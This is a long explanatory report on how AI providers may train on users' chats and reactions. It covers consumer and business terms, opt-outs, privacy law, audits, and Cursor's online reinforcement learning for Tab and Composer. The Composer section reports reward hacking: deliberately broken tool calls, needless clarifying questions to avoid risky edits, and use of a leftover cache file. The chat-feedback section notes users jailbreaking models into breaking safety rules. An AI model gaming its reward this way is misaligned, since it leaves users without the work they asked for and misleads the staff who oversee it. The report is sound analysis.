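| What does the provider learn without training? | Possibly enough to compete with its customers | Patterns of use and signs of abuse | Mostly outside their argument |

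## Whose interactions may be used for training

Whether a provider may train on the developer's remark about the warehouse depends mainly on who pays for her account. Most providers may use it if she has a personal plan, unless she turns this off in her settings. If she has a company plan, most need someone at the company to agree first. Both rules have exceptions, and the easiest one to trigger is by clicking the thumbs-down button.

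### The terms, product by product

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, data sharing is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and still keep their chat history. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a single setting, Keep Activity, that controls both training and history, so Gemini users who opt out of training also lose the record of future chats and the use of some connected apps.

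Accounts differ on whether Anthropic trains on individuals' Claude chats by default. Anthropic says it uses these chats to improve its models if users choose to allow it. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) compared the consumer terms of Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026 and concluded that both companies train by default unless the user opts out. Both descriptions are defensible. When Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, it asked existing users to decide, but the switch in the notice was already set to "on", so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading the notice agreed to training.

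Grok's maker, xAI, is now SpaceX's AI unit and is also called SpaceXAI. xAI (2025) reserved the right to train on individuals' prompts and Grok's replies unless they opted out, and promised not to use business customers' content. In some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out.

Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions when a setting called Privacy Mode is off. Cursor's *Privacy and data* describes Privacy Mode as on by default for "all team members" in one place and for "Enterprise teams" in another, so the administrator of a small team should check the setting. Meta's entry below has the weakest support because its source, Axios' *What AI knows about you* (2024), covers Facebook and Instagram, not Meta's chatbot specifically.

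| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts | How to opt out | Retention | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on by default | Off by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Saved chats until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Nov 2026 |
| Claude | On if the user allows it; the 2025 notice preset the switch to "on" | Off by default | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" | Up to 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off | Aug 2026 (individual), Apr 2026 (business) |
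| Gemini | On while Keep Activity is on | Off by default | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; 3 years for chats that human reviewers see | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | On by default | Unclear | Possible only in Europe and Brazil | Unclear | Nov 2024 |
| Grok | On by default | Off | Turn off "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | May 2025 |
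| GitHub Copilot | On by default since 24 April 2026 | Off | Change the setting under "Privacy" | Up to 5 years, often less | July 2026 |
| Cursor | On when Privacy Mode is off | Off by default, at least for Enterprise teams | Turn on Privacy Mode | In Privacy Mode, model providers keep nothing, with some exceptions | June and Nov 2026 |

The 30-day figure for Claude comes from the privacy company DeleteMe, and S&P Global gives the same usual period.

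### What an opt-out leaves open

Opting out mostly affects future data. OpenAI, Google, xAI and GitHub all word their promises in terms of new chats or new data. According to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic also stops using chats it has already stored in training runs that begin after the user opts out. Runs already under way still use the data, and finished models keep what they learned from it.

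A provider's main training setting doesn't always cover all of a user's data. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on the wider environment in which the agent works, and changing the main ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. During sessions in Daybreak, one of OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, OpenAI may use content from a personal account to improve its models even when the user has opted out, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data and using that to improve its services.

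Cursor's help page has a similar gap that readers can miss. One question on the page is whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on data from Grok Bot, an agent that Cursor helped to build. Cursor replies that Grok Bot "runs on a separate product surface with its own data flows", without confirming that Privacy Mode prevents this training.

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down usually overrides an opt-out for that conversation. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a single answer, the entire conversation may be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train on it. It leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user pasted it into the chat. When a user rates a response, Google collects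 the last 24 hours of their chats, along with uploaded files and material from connected apps, and trained reviewers read it. GitHub is an exception, since it counts ratings among the interaction data that an opt-out withholds.

The exception matters more on business accounts, where Anthropic treats feedback through the rating buttons as permission to train. If the insurer's claims handler clicks thumbs down on a bad draft, she may release the policy wording, the claimant's file and her own explanation about one-sided hail for training, though nobody with authority to sign a contract has agreed to it. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the buttons. OpenAI says API customers can opt in by, for example, giving feedback in its Playground, a web page for trying out its models.

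Users rate only a small share of their conversations, so this exception makes little text available for training. But those conversations are unusually instructive, because a thumbs down marks a case where the model probably failed and the user noticed. An insurer worried about Nadella's "exhaust" would do well to check this setting first.

### How the defaults changed

OpenAI used its API customers' prompts to train InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others, and OpenAI then trained the model towards the answers they preferred. The prompts came mostly from the Playground, and OpenAI excluded those from customers' live products. It used no more than 200 prompts from any one user and showed users a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The final reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from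 the API, which is a tiny amount of text compared with the amount used in pretraining.

The default OpenAI adopted for the API on 1 March 2023 was still in place on 26 July 2026, according to the *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

Anthropic had not trained on individual users' chats by default. In 2025 it announced new terms that let it train on chats from the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts, if users allowed it. Anthropic said it would keep those users' chats for five years. It moved the date the terms took effect from 28 September to 8 October.

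GitHub followed on 25 March 2026, announcing that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The data includes prompts, surrounding code, users' reactions, comments, the structure of the project and how the user moves around in it. Anyone who had already opted out of an earlier data-collection setting stayed opted out. GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for their own training.

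Interactions on Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are exempt from training, as is work in any repository (a project's stored code and its history) that belongs to an enterprise, so the owner of the code can matter as well as the type of account. A developer could use her personal Copilot plan on an enterprise's repository without giving GitHub training data, but she would not have that protection in an ordinary private repository.

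The exemption for private code "at rest" gives little protection because it doesn't cover the snippets that Copilot reads during a live session. GitHub says it chose the phrase deliberately. Over a year of work, Copilot might read most of the important files, so the exemption protects neglected code better than code under active development.

GitHub justified the change by reporting that it had already trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees and had seen "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". This shows that GitHub thinks the data is worth collecting, but the company gave no figure and didn't specify whose acceptance rates rose. The exhaust claim requires that what the model learned carry over to other people's code. An increase among outside users would show that, but an increase among Microsoft's own engineers might only mean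 that the model had learned Microsoft's habits.

Dinneen and Vagle expect promises to business customers to weaken as providers gain market power. These changes don't support that prediction so far. OpenAI strengthened its promise to API customers in 2023, and when Anthropic and GitHub later loosened theirs, the changes applied only to individuals. Anthropic did tighten its demands on business customers in 2026, but those demands concerned storage, not training. S&P Global expects users to split into professionals who benefit from legal protection and consumers who supply the data. Consumers who pay for Plus or Pro remain in the second group, because the training defaults apply to them too.

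### What "improve" and "train" cover

OpenAI's promise to business customers uses the words "develop or improve", while Anthropic's uses "train". Both cover ordinary training on an insurer's sessions. Dinneen and Vagle list several less obvious uses and consider it unclear whether the contracts cover them. An ordinary reading of the words might give the following answers.

| May the provider use customer content to... | OpenAI's wording | Anthropic's wording |
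|---|---|---|
| build an evaluation? | Probably not, since the purpose is to improve a service | Probably yes, since a test doesn't change any weights |
| train a safety classifier (a model that flags abuse)? | Probably not, unless an internal tool falls outside "the Services" | No, since a classifier is itself a model |
| decide which model should answer which kind of request? | Probably not | No if the router is a trained model; yes if staff write its rules by hand |
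| produce de-identified summaries of what customers do? | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's verb is broader, and its own description of its opt-in supports the broad reading. Business customers can choose to share data, which OpenAI then uses to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and inform future evaluation and training. If customers must opt in before OpenAI may build evaluations from their prompts, the default promise presumably rules out that use. But this description is on a help page, and a court would start from the contract.

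Anthropic's wording is narrower but in one respect easier to apply, because "train models" has a fairly definite technical meaning that includes training a classifier. For personal accounts, Anthropic says it may train its Safeguards team's models on flagged chats. Its explanation for commercial products lists no such exception.

Neither verb settles whether a provider may train on summaries of conversations, because it is unclear whether a summary counts as customer content. Both contracts define customer content roughly as what the customer submits and what the service generates in response. Suppose a provider runs a model over a million conversations and produces the note "insurers often correct drafts that treat hail damage on one side of a house as a total loss". No customer typed that sentence or received it as a response. Anthropic has published a method for sorting de-identified conversations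 into clusters by use, partly to monitor safety, so the technique exists. The contracts don't make clear whether a provider could train on such notes, and this is the most serious gap in their wording because Nadella fears losing exactly this kind of general lesson. Metadata, such as when an employee works or how often she rejects a draft, raises the same doubt.

A provider could answer that it wrote these terms to reassure customers and that relying on a strained reading would destroy their trust. That is a good reason to expect restraint. But if the provider has no plans to use the gaps, it would also give up little by writing clearer terms.

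### What privacy law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a chat contains information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses that information. Its contract with the user usually covers answering a question, but training is a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. The two realistic options are consent and "legitimate interests".

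Consent requires a clear act by the user. In Planet49, a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's highest court held that a pre-ticked box is not enough. A training setting that is on by default would have trouble meeting that standard.

A company that relies on legitimate interests does not need people's prior consent to use their data. It must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Those people can object, which is why European users generally get an opt-out even from companies that offer none elsewhere. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with Gemini chats, but asks for consent before it uses audio and live recordings. GitHub added AI development to its list of legitimate interests for users in the UK and the European Economic Area.

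The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model. It said each case must be assessed under the three-part test and stressed how people could reasonably expect their data to be used. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, though it ruled in urgent proceedings rather than after a full trial. Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, examined X's use of public posts to train Grok and concluded that the opt-out X had offered since July 2024 satisfied Swiss law. It added that users share responsibility for using the settings.

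Training on private chats is harder to justify than training on public posts in some ways and easier in others. People expect more privacy when they describe an illness to a chatbot than when they post a holiday photograph. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion or sexual orientation, and a provider can't easily filter all of it out of millions of chats. But a provider can notify its own users and let them turn training on or off, which it can't do for everyone mentioned on a public web page. Italy's regulator came closest to addressing the use of private chats when it fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on users' personal data without first establishing a legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

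The GDPR offers little protection against what Nadella describes, because business know-how, such as the rule about one-sided hail, identifies nobody and so is not personal data. The claimant's name and address are personal data. The insurer normally decides why they are processed, and the AI provider acts on its instructions. A provider that trained on the claim file for its own purposes would become answerable as if it had been in charge from the start. The insurer would also need a legal basis to release its claimants' data, which is another reason to disable the rating buttons.

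American users have no comparable federal law. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed the leading developers' privacy policies against California's privacy act, the most comprehensive in the country. Most developers left it to users to opt out of training, and some offered no opt-out. All of them also spread their rules on chat data across documents other than the main privacy policy. Users have to look on help pages to find the ChatGPT exceptions, for example. S&P Global doubts that agreeing to such terms means much when few people could be expected to read or understand them.

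### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can see what data leaves a computer, but not what the provider does with it afterwards. In July 2026 a security researcher recorded the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, and found that it uploaded whole repositories, including their history and files the agent had not read (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*). In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

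The uploads seemed to stop soon after the researcher published, without users installing an update. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, promised to delete everything uploaded until then, and the company said it kept no code from customers with zero data retention. It also published the program's source code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports remnants of the upload feature in that code, apparently disabled. So outsiders could establish what the program had sent and that the new version no longer sent it. They couldn't confirm the deletion or tell whether anyone had trained on the files, so the uploads are evidence of careless or greedy collection but not of training.

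The insurer could test whether its prompts were used for training by including an invented phrase in them, such as a fictitious clause about "marlstone gutters", and asking the next model to complete it. A correct completion would be strong evidence of training, but a failure would show very little, because a model rarely memorises a phrase it has seen only a few times and the provider may filter out odd strings. Also, a provider that used the handler's rejections only as a reward signal could teach the model better judgement about hail without teaching it any of her words.

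Companies' own disclosures are too coarse to fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers' openness, added measures for usage data that year. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. According to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the same scoring, xAI received no points for disclosing which usage data it trains on, notifying users, or giving outsiders access to the training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that its o3 and o4-mini models learned partly from "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This wording does not distinguish unpaid subscribers from paid experts.

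The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content and state in it whether they trained on users' interactions. OpenAI (2026) published one for GPT-5.2 that also applies to later releases in the model's lifecycle. Such a summary can show that a provider trained on user data, but not whether that data included business customers' chats. A provider that trains only on personal accounts would answer yes, and so would one that breaks its contracts by training on business chats.

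Customers have little hope of tracing where their data went if a provider's own engineers have to investigate. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, so one group now owns a model developer and a popular tool that handles other companies' code. In the weeks before the launch of Grok Bot that month, Cursor's engineers noticed a potential problem, and staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The fact that staff investigated does not establish that the data reached SpaceX.

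### What would settle it

An independent auditor with access to the provider's systems could list every dataset behind a particular checkpoint, trace each one to the accounts it came from, and look for records that the provider's terms exclude. She could check a random sample instead of every record. If business chats made up one in a thousand records, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of containing none. A sample without any would therefore be good evidence that the true share is below 0.1%. But a dataset of ten million chats could still contain nearly 10,000 business chats.

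The sample is useful only if its labels are accurate, and providers can remove the information the auditor needs when they unlink chats from accounts to protect privacy. She could work around this by opening business accounts and opted-out personal accounts, holding distinctive conversations on them, rating a few answers, and then searching the training data for all the conversations. The rated ones might legitimately appear there, but the others should not.

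An audit can only test a promise with a definite meaning, so the contracts would need to change first. Dinneen and Vagle propose that customer content should include anything a provider infers or synthesises from a customer's use, which would cover the note about hail. They would also replace lists of forbidden uses with lists of permitted ones, such as counting tokens, and forbid everything else. A provider would then need the customer's permission to use a new technique, even one the contract hadn't anticipated.

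Large companies are better placed to insist that vendors limit data collection and training. S&P Global found that 40% of multinationals use contracts to do this, compared with 27% of local and national firms. For other customers, Dinneen and Vagle suggest a legal duty like the one on American telephone companies, which need a customer's consent to use what they learn from carrying that customer's calls to market other services.

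## How a coding tool learns from its users' reactions

Cursor has published the most detailed account of a provider learning from its users' reactions as they work. It trains two models this way. Tab suggests a developer's next edit as she types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. Cursor chose the measures and ran the tests behind the figures for both models, and an outsider couldn't repeat the tests without Cursor's users.

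### A reward for staying silent

Each time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts what she will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and she can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described how Cursor trains it in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

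Unwanted suggestions break a developer's concentration, and a better model wouldn't eliminate them all. When she starts a new line, there may be ten reasonable things she could write. Even a perfect model could only guess which one she wants, so it should show nothing.

One solution is to add a filter that hides weak suggestions, without changing the model. GitHub Copilot had one in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite. A simple statistical model produced a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to teach the Tab model itself when not to make a suggestion, because that model already represents the code in far more detail than 11 features can. In simplified form, the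 reward looks like this:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tab shows a suggestion and the developer accepts it | 0.75 |
| Tab shows a suggestion and the developer rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the developer would accept a particular suggestion. If Tab shows it, the expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When the chance of acceptance, p, is 0.4, the expected reward is 0.15, which is higher than the 0 Tab gets for showing nothing. When p is 0.1, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

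Cursor could choose a different threshold. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection gives an expected reward of p − t, where p is the probability of acceptance. At a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. The model learns from developers' reactions how likely an acceptance is, but Cursor's staff decide how many interruptions an acceptance is worth. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for Tab's ability to jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

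### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor still has to turn a great many rewards into changes in the weights, and it does this with a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In similar situations the model sometimes suggests one thing and sometimes another, and training shifts the probabilities according to the reward that each choice earned. In symbols:

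∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model receives with those weights. The state s is the code in front of the developer, the action a is what Tab did, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. π(a | s; θ) is the probability that a model with these weights takes that action in that state. ∇ gives the change in the weights that makes a quantity rise fastest, and E is an average over what the model did.

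For each suggestion, Cursor calculates which change to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. An acceptance therefore makes the suggestion more likely, and a rejection makes it less likely by a smaller amount. Suppose Tab keeps proposing a print statement after each database query, and developers accept it 10% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the rewards total 75 for the 100 acceptances and −225 for the 900 rejections, so Tab ends up proposing the print statement less often.

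The average in the formula has to cover actions the model takes with its current weights, which researchers call on-policy data. After the update, Tab might propose a log entry where it used to propose a print statement, and no developer has reacted to that yet. Training on the old records would keep discouraging print statements that Tab has already stopped proposing. Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint, collect developers' reactions, and use them for the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Cursor described the method. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million would arrive in that time, though some come from people whose Privacy Mode setting forbids training on their data.

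If Tab never made a suggestion in some situation, it would collect no reactions there, so training could not correct it even if developers would have welcomed one. Tab therefore has to keep showing users some suggestions that seem unpromising.

### Fewer interruptions, about as many good ideas

Cursor released a Tab model trained this way in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor didn't publish the old acceptance rate. If it was 25%, the 28% is a relative increase, and the number of requests stayed the same, then developers would accept about 25 of every 79 suggestions from the new model, compared with 25 of every 100 from the old one.

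| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accept rate | 25% | 32% |
| Accepted | 25 | about 25 |
| Rejected | 75 | about 54 |
| Total simplified reward | 0 | about 5.5 |

Developers accept about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all of the extra reward comes from avoided rejections. The assumed 25% starting rate hardly matters, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01 regardless.

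Better timing could therefore explain almost the whole improvement. If someone deleted 21 rejected suggestions from the old model's 100 and changed nothing else, developers would accept 25 of the remaining 79, and the accept rate would rise by 27%. The new model could achieve this without being any better at programming. It would need to predict accurately which suggestions developers will reject, because real filters also delete some that people would have accepted. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that in A/B tests at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, a separate filter raised the accept rate but lowered the share of code that the tool completed. Tab either avoided that loss or made up for it with better suggestions, and Cursor's totals don't show which.

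The accept rate is an incomplete measure of help, since a tool can raise it by offering only short, obvious completions such as a closing bracket. GitHub tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. Cursor did not report that count for Tab.

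GitHub got almost the same numbers as Cursor without a live loop. When it tested its November 2025 model for suggesting the next edit, Copilot showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and developers accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate. GitHub had first trained a model on changes its engineers had submitted for review, but it performed worse than an ordinary language model. Finished changes don't record the order of the edits, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave the code alone. Recordings of editing sessions from volunteers inside the company worked much better, and a small, carefully chosen set worked better than a larger one. GitHub then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a large language model judged the suggestions.

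The two companies started from different models, so the similar numbers don't prove that the methods are equally good. But GitHub's experience supports one part of the exhaust claim, because the model learned something from records of people at work that it could not learn from finished code. It weakens another part, because GitHub got enough of those records from its own staff.

Some of the gain needs no training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which the team kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after a developer had ignored it. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%.

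### The same loop for an agent

Composer is harder to train on reactions, because it may read twenty files, run the tests and edit five places before the developer responds. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks. In a March 2026 post about Composer, Jackson and colleagues argued that a simulation can copy a developer's computer quite well but the developer much less well. They therefore added a stage that uses real sessions, which they call real-time RL.

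Cursor's editor records how developers respond to the current version of Composer. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from these sessions, because a single reaction is a poor guide to how well the agent worked. Cursor converts the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, to catch unexpected regressions, and releases it only if none are significant. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained.

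Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. If developers had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would raise that to about 82. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The changes may also be connected, since an agent that answers 10% faster might annoy people less even if its code is no better.

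Other kinds of training have improved Composer much more, though on a different measure. Its CursorBench score rose from 44.2% for Composer 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, which Cursor credits to further pretraining and a large run of simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the next version's progress mainly to harder simulated tasks, with 25 times as many synthetic ones, and to a method that inserts short written hints where the agent went wrong. It doesn't mention the live loop.

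In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, called live training "pretty inefficient", partly because expensive chips sit idle while Cursor waits for users' reactions. In a simulation, Composer can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the good attempts with the bad ones. A developer makes a request once and sees one attempt, so if it fails, Cursor can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was very hard.

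A failed live attempt also annoys a customer, while a failed simulation only uses computing time. So Cursor can't train a model from scratch on live reactions, because developers would abandon a bad model and leave it with no reactions to learn from. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the training infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top". Cassano wouldn't describe Composer's reward signal, so outsiders don't know how much weight Cursor gives to each kind of reaction.

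### How Composer avoided bad scores

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better work. Cursor has described two cases in Composer's live training.

At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. As an invented example, if success scores 1, failure scores −1 and Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no score because Cursor discards the example. Broken calls could become more likely without being rewarded, because each honest failure made honest attempts at such tasks a little less likely and left more probability for everything else, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

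In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the developer clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could not lose reward over code it never wrote. Asking is sometimes the right thing to do, and the developer with the late-night invoices would have been glad if the assistant had asked what else used the database column. But the reward did not penalize asking too many questions, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

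Both tricks depended on an option that carried no penalty. Tab also has one, which is to show no suggestion, and Cursor wants Tab to use it because the developer can simply keep typing. But a developer who asks an agent for a fix and gets a needless question still doesn't have the fix.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't done, whereas an agent that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score. The needless questions support this only in part, since users' annoyance corrects the model only if it affects the reward. Users were getting fewer edits, but the reward kept favouring questions until staff looked at the editing rate and intervened.

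Simulated training allows different shortcuts. To make some of its synthetic tasks, Cursor takes a working program, removes a feature and rewards the agent for rebuilding it. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function looked like. That shortcut wouldn't help in a live session, where the developer asks for something that doesn't exist yet.

### What other companies have published

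No other provider appears to have published a loop like Cursor's, which uses users' reactions directly as rewards and releases a new version within hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation built as a research tool. Several companies have described slower methods, which help answer whether a model that learns from some people's reactions gets better at other people's work, a question Cursor's figures leave open.

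Tencent's completion tool, CodeBuddy, learns from the code that developers end up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software records the code before and after the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion, then waits until the developer has moved on. The code now between those two blocks is treated as the answer the model should have given. Another language model trims it to a sensible length, and a check removes bad code and passwords. The main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the requests the tool handled in a day. Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

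Tencent then gave the model to outside users, whose accept rate was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for the older model. The exhaust claim requires this kind of transfer. But the learning that transferred may have been mostly about what to suggest and how much, because the share of outside users' code that the tool wrote rose much less, from 36.05% to 40.58%. Dong and colleagues also don't describe a randomised comparison for these figures, so other changes to the product could have contributed.

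*The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, comes closer to isolating the value of the reactions. The team compared training a model on the plain text of engineers' sessions with a method that also used the engineers' verdicts, pushing the model towards turns they had approved and away from those they had rejected. With the verdicts, the share of tasks solved rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software bugs, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on one of the company's internal benchmarks. The public bugs came from other people's projects, so at least some of what the model learned from the verdicts applied beyond the engineers' own work.

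Simply discarding the rejected turns lowered the model's average score on three public benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because unsuccessful turns still contain much useful material. All of this training used stored records, so it included no reactions to the model's own new behaviour.

In GitHub's latest method, users' reactions affect the model's weights indirectly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes using a language model as a judge that gives the rewards. The team compared its judgements with developers' past reactions, and an AI agent rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, the judge's false negatives had fallen by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%. The team had also tried using simple rules to choose training examples from the recorded outcomes, but this alone didn't improve the results.

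### Why code suits this kind of learning

Users' reactions are easier to learn from in coding than at the insurer's claims desk. They come quickly, usually within an hour for Composer and almost at once for Tab. The results can also be checked by compiling the program and running its tests. A developer who keeps bad code may have to repair it later, so she has a reason to review it carefully. If a claims handler wrongly approves a payment for hail damage, the mistake may go unnoticed for a year, and the evidence may turn up in a system that the AI provider never sees.

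Cursor also owns the editor and the model. Its editor can record whether an edit is still in the code later, and its staff can change the reward and release a new checkpoint on the same day. A laboratory that sells only access to a model sees the request and the answer but may never learn what the developer did with the answer. Owning the product also lets a company reuse its records. For example, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, trillions of tokens of Cursor data went into Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI.

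These advantages may shrink even in coding. As agents take on jobs that last for hours, developers will react less often, though each reaction will be to a finished piece of work. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle again. Long jobs also make it harder to tell which of several hundred actions led to a good or bad reaction at the end.

A loop like Composer's would probably register the invoice developer's session as a rejected edit, a dissatisfied follow-up and then an edit that stayed in the code. Her sentence about the warehouse would count mainly as a sign that something had gone wrong. Over thousands of similar sessions, Composer might learn to check what else uses a database column before changing what the column stores, but it would be unlikely to learn that this shop's warehouse needs UTC. Jackson and colleagues mention that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer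 tailored to particular organisations. A version trained on her own company's sessions could learn facts like the warehouse's need for UTC.

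## What chat feedback teaches a model, and how it misleads

Cursor can check later whether an edit is still in the code, but an ordinary conversation gives a provider no such check. If someone asks a chatbot how to fill in a tax form, reads the answer and closes the window, the provider never finds out whether she filled it in correctly. At best, a provider sees the user's next message. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to click the thumbs buttons at 1% to 3%, and those who do often hold extreme opinions.

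### How often people complain

Researchers outside the AI labs can study this because two large collections of chats are public. WildChat holds over a million conversations between OpenAI's models and people who shared their logs in exchange for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors test models against one another. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 of these conversations. A message counted as positive feedback if it praised the previous answer, and as negative if the user rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it, or asked for something that was missing.

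More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance after using a language model to sort WildChat's messages. About 26.5% tried a request again with some comment on what was wrong or missing, and 1.25% were praise. The figures depend on what counts as a complaint. Someone who asks for a label on a chart's axis may be unhappy with the chart, or may have just thought of the label. In the data behind *DRIFT*, which is labeled by whether the user seemed satisfied, 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction.

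Praise is also a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS logs they were also the worst written, and many came from people who tried to talk a model out of its safety rules and thanked it when it complied. A provider that rewarded every praised answer would partly be rewarding the model for breaking its safety rules.

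A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may like an answer without copying it, and that some answers are more likely to get a reaction than others. People often copy code, but few would copy advice about a quarrel with a sister. If a provider treated copying as approval, it would conclude that its model was much better at code than at advice.

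### Whether the complaint itself helps

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the content of a complaint improves a model. They took requests that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in another they added the failed answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small open-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. They tested the models on MTBench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. A language model scored the answers, and higher scores are better. These are the results for the WildChat conversations.

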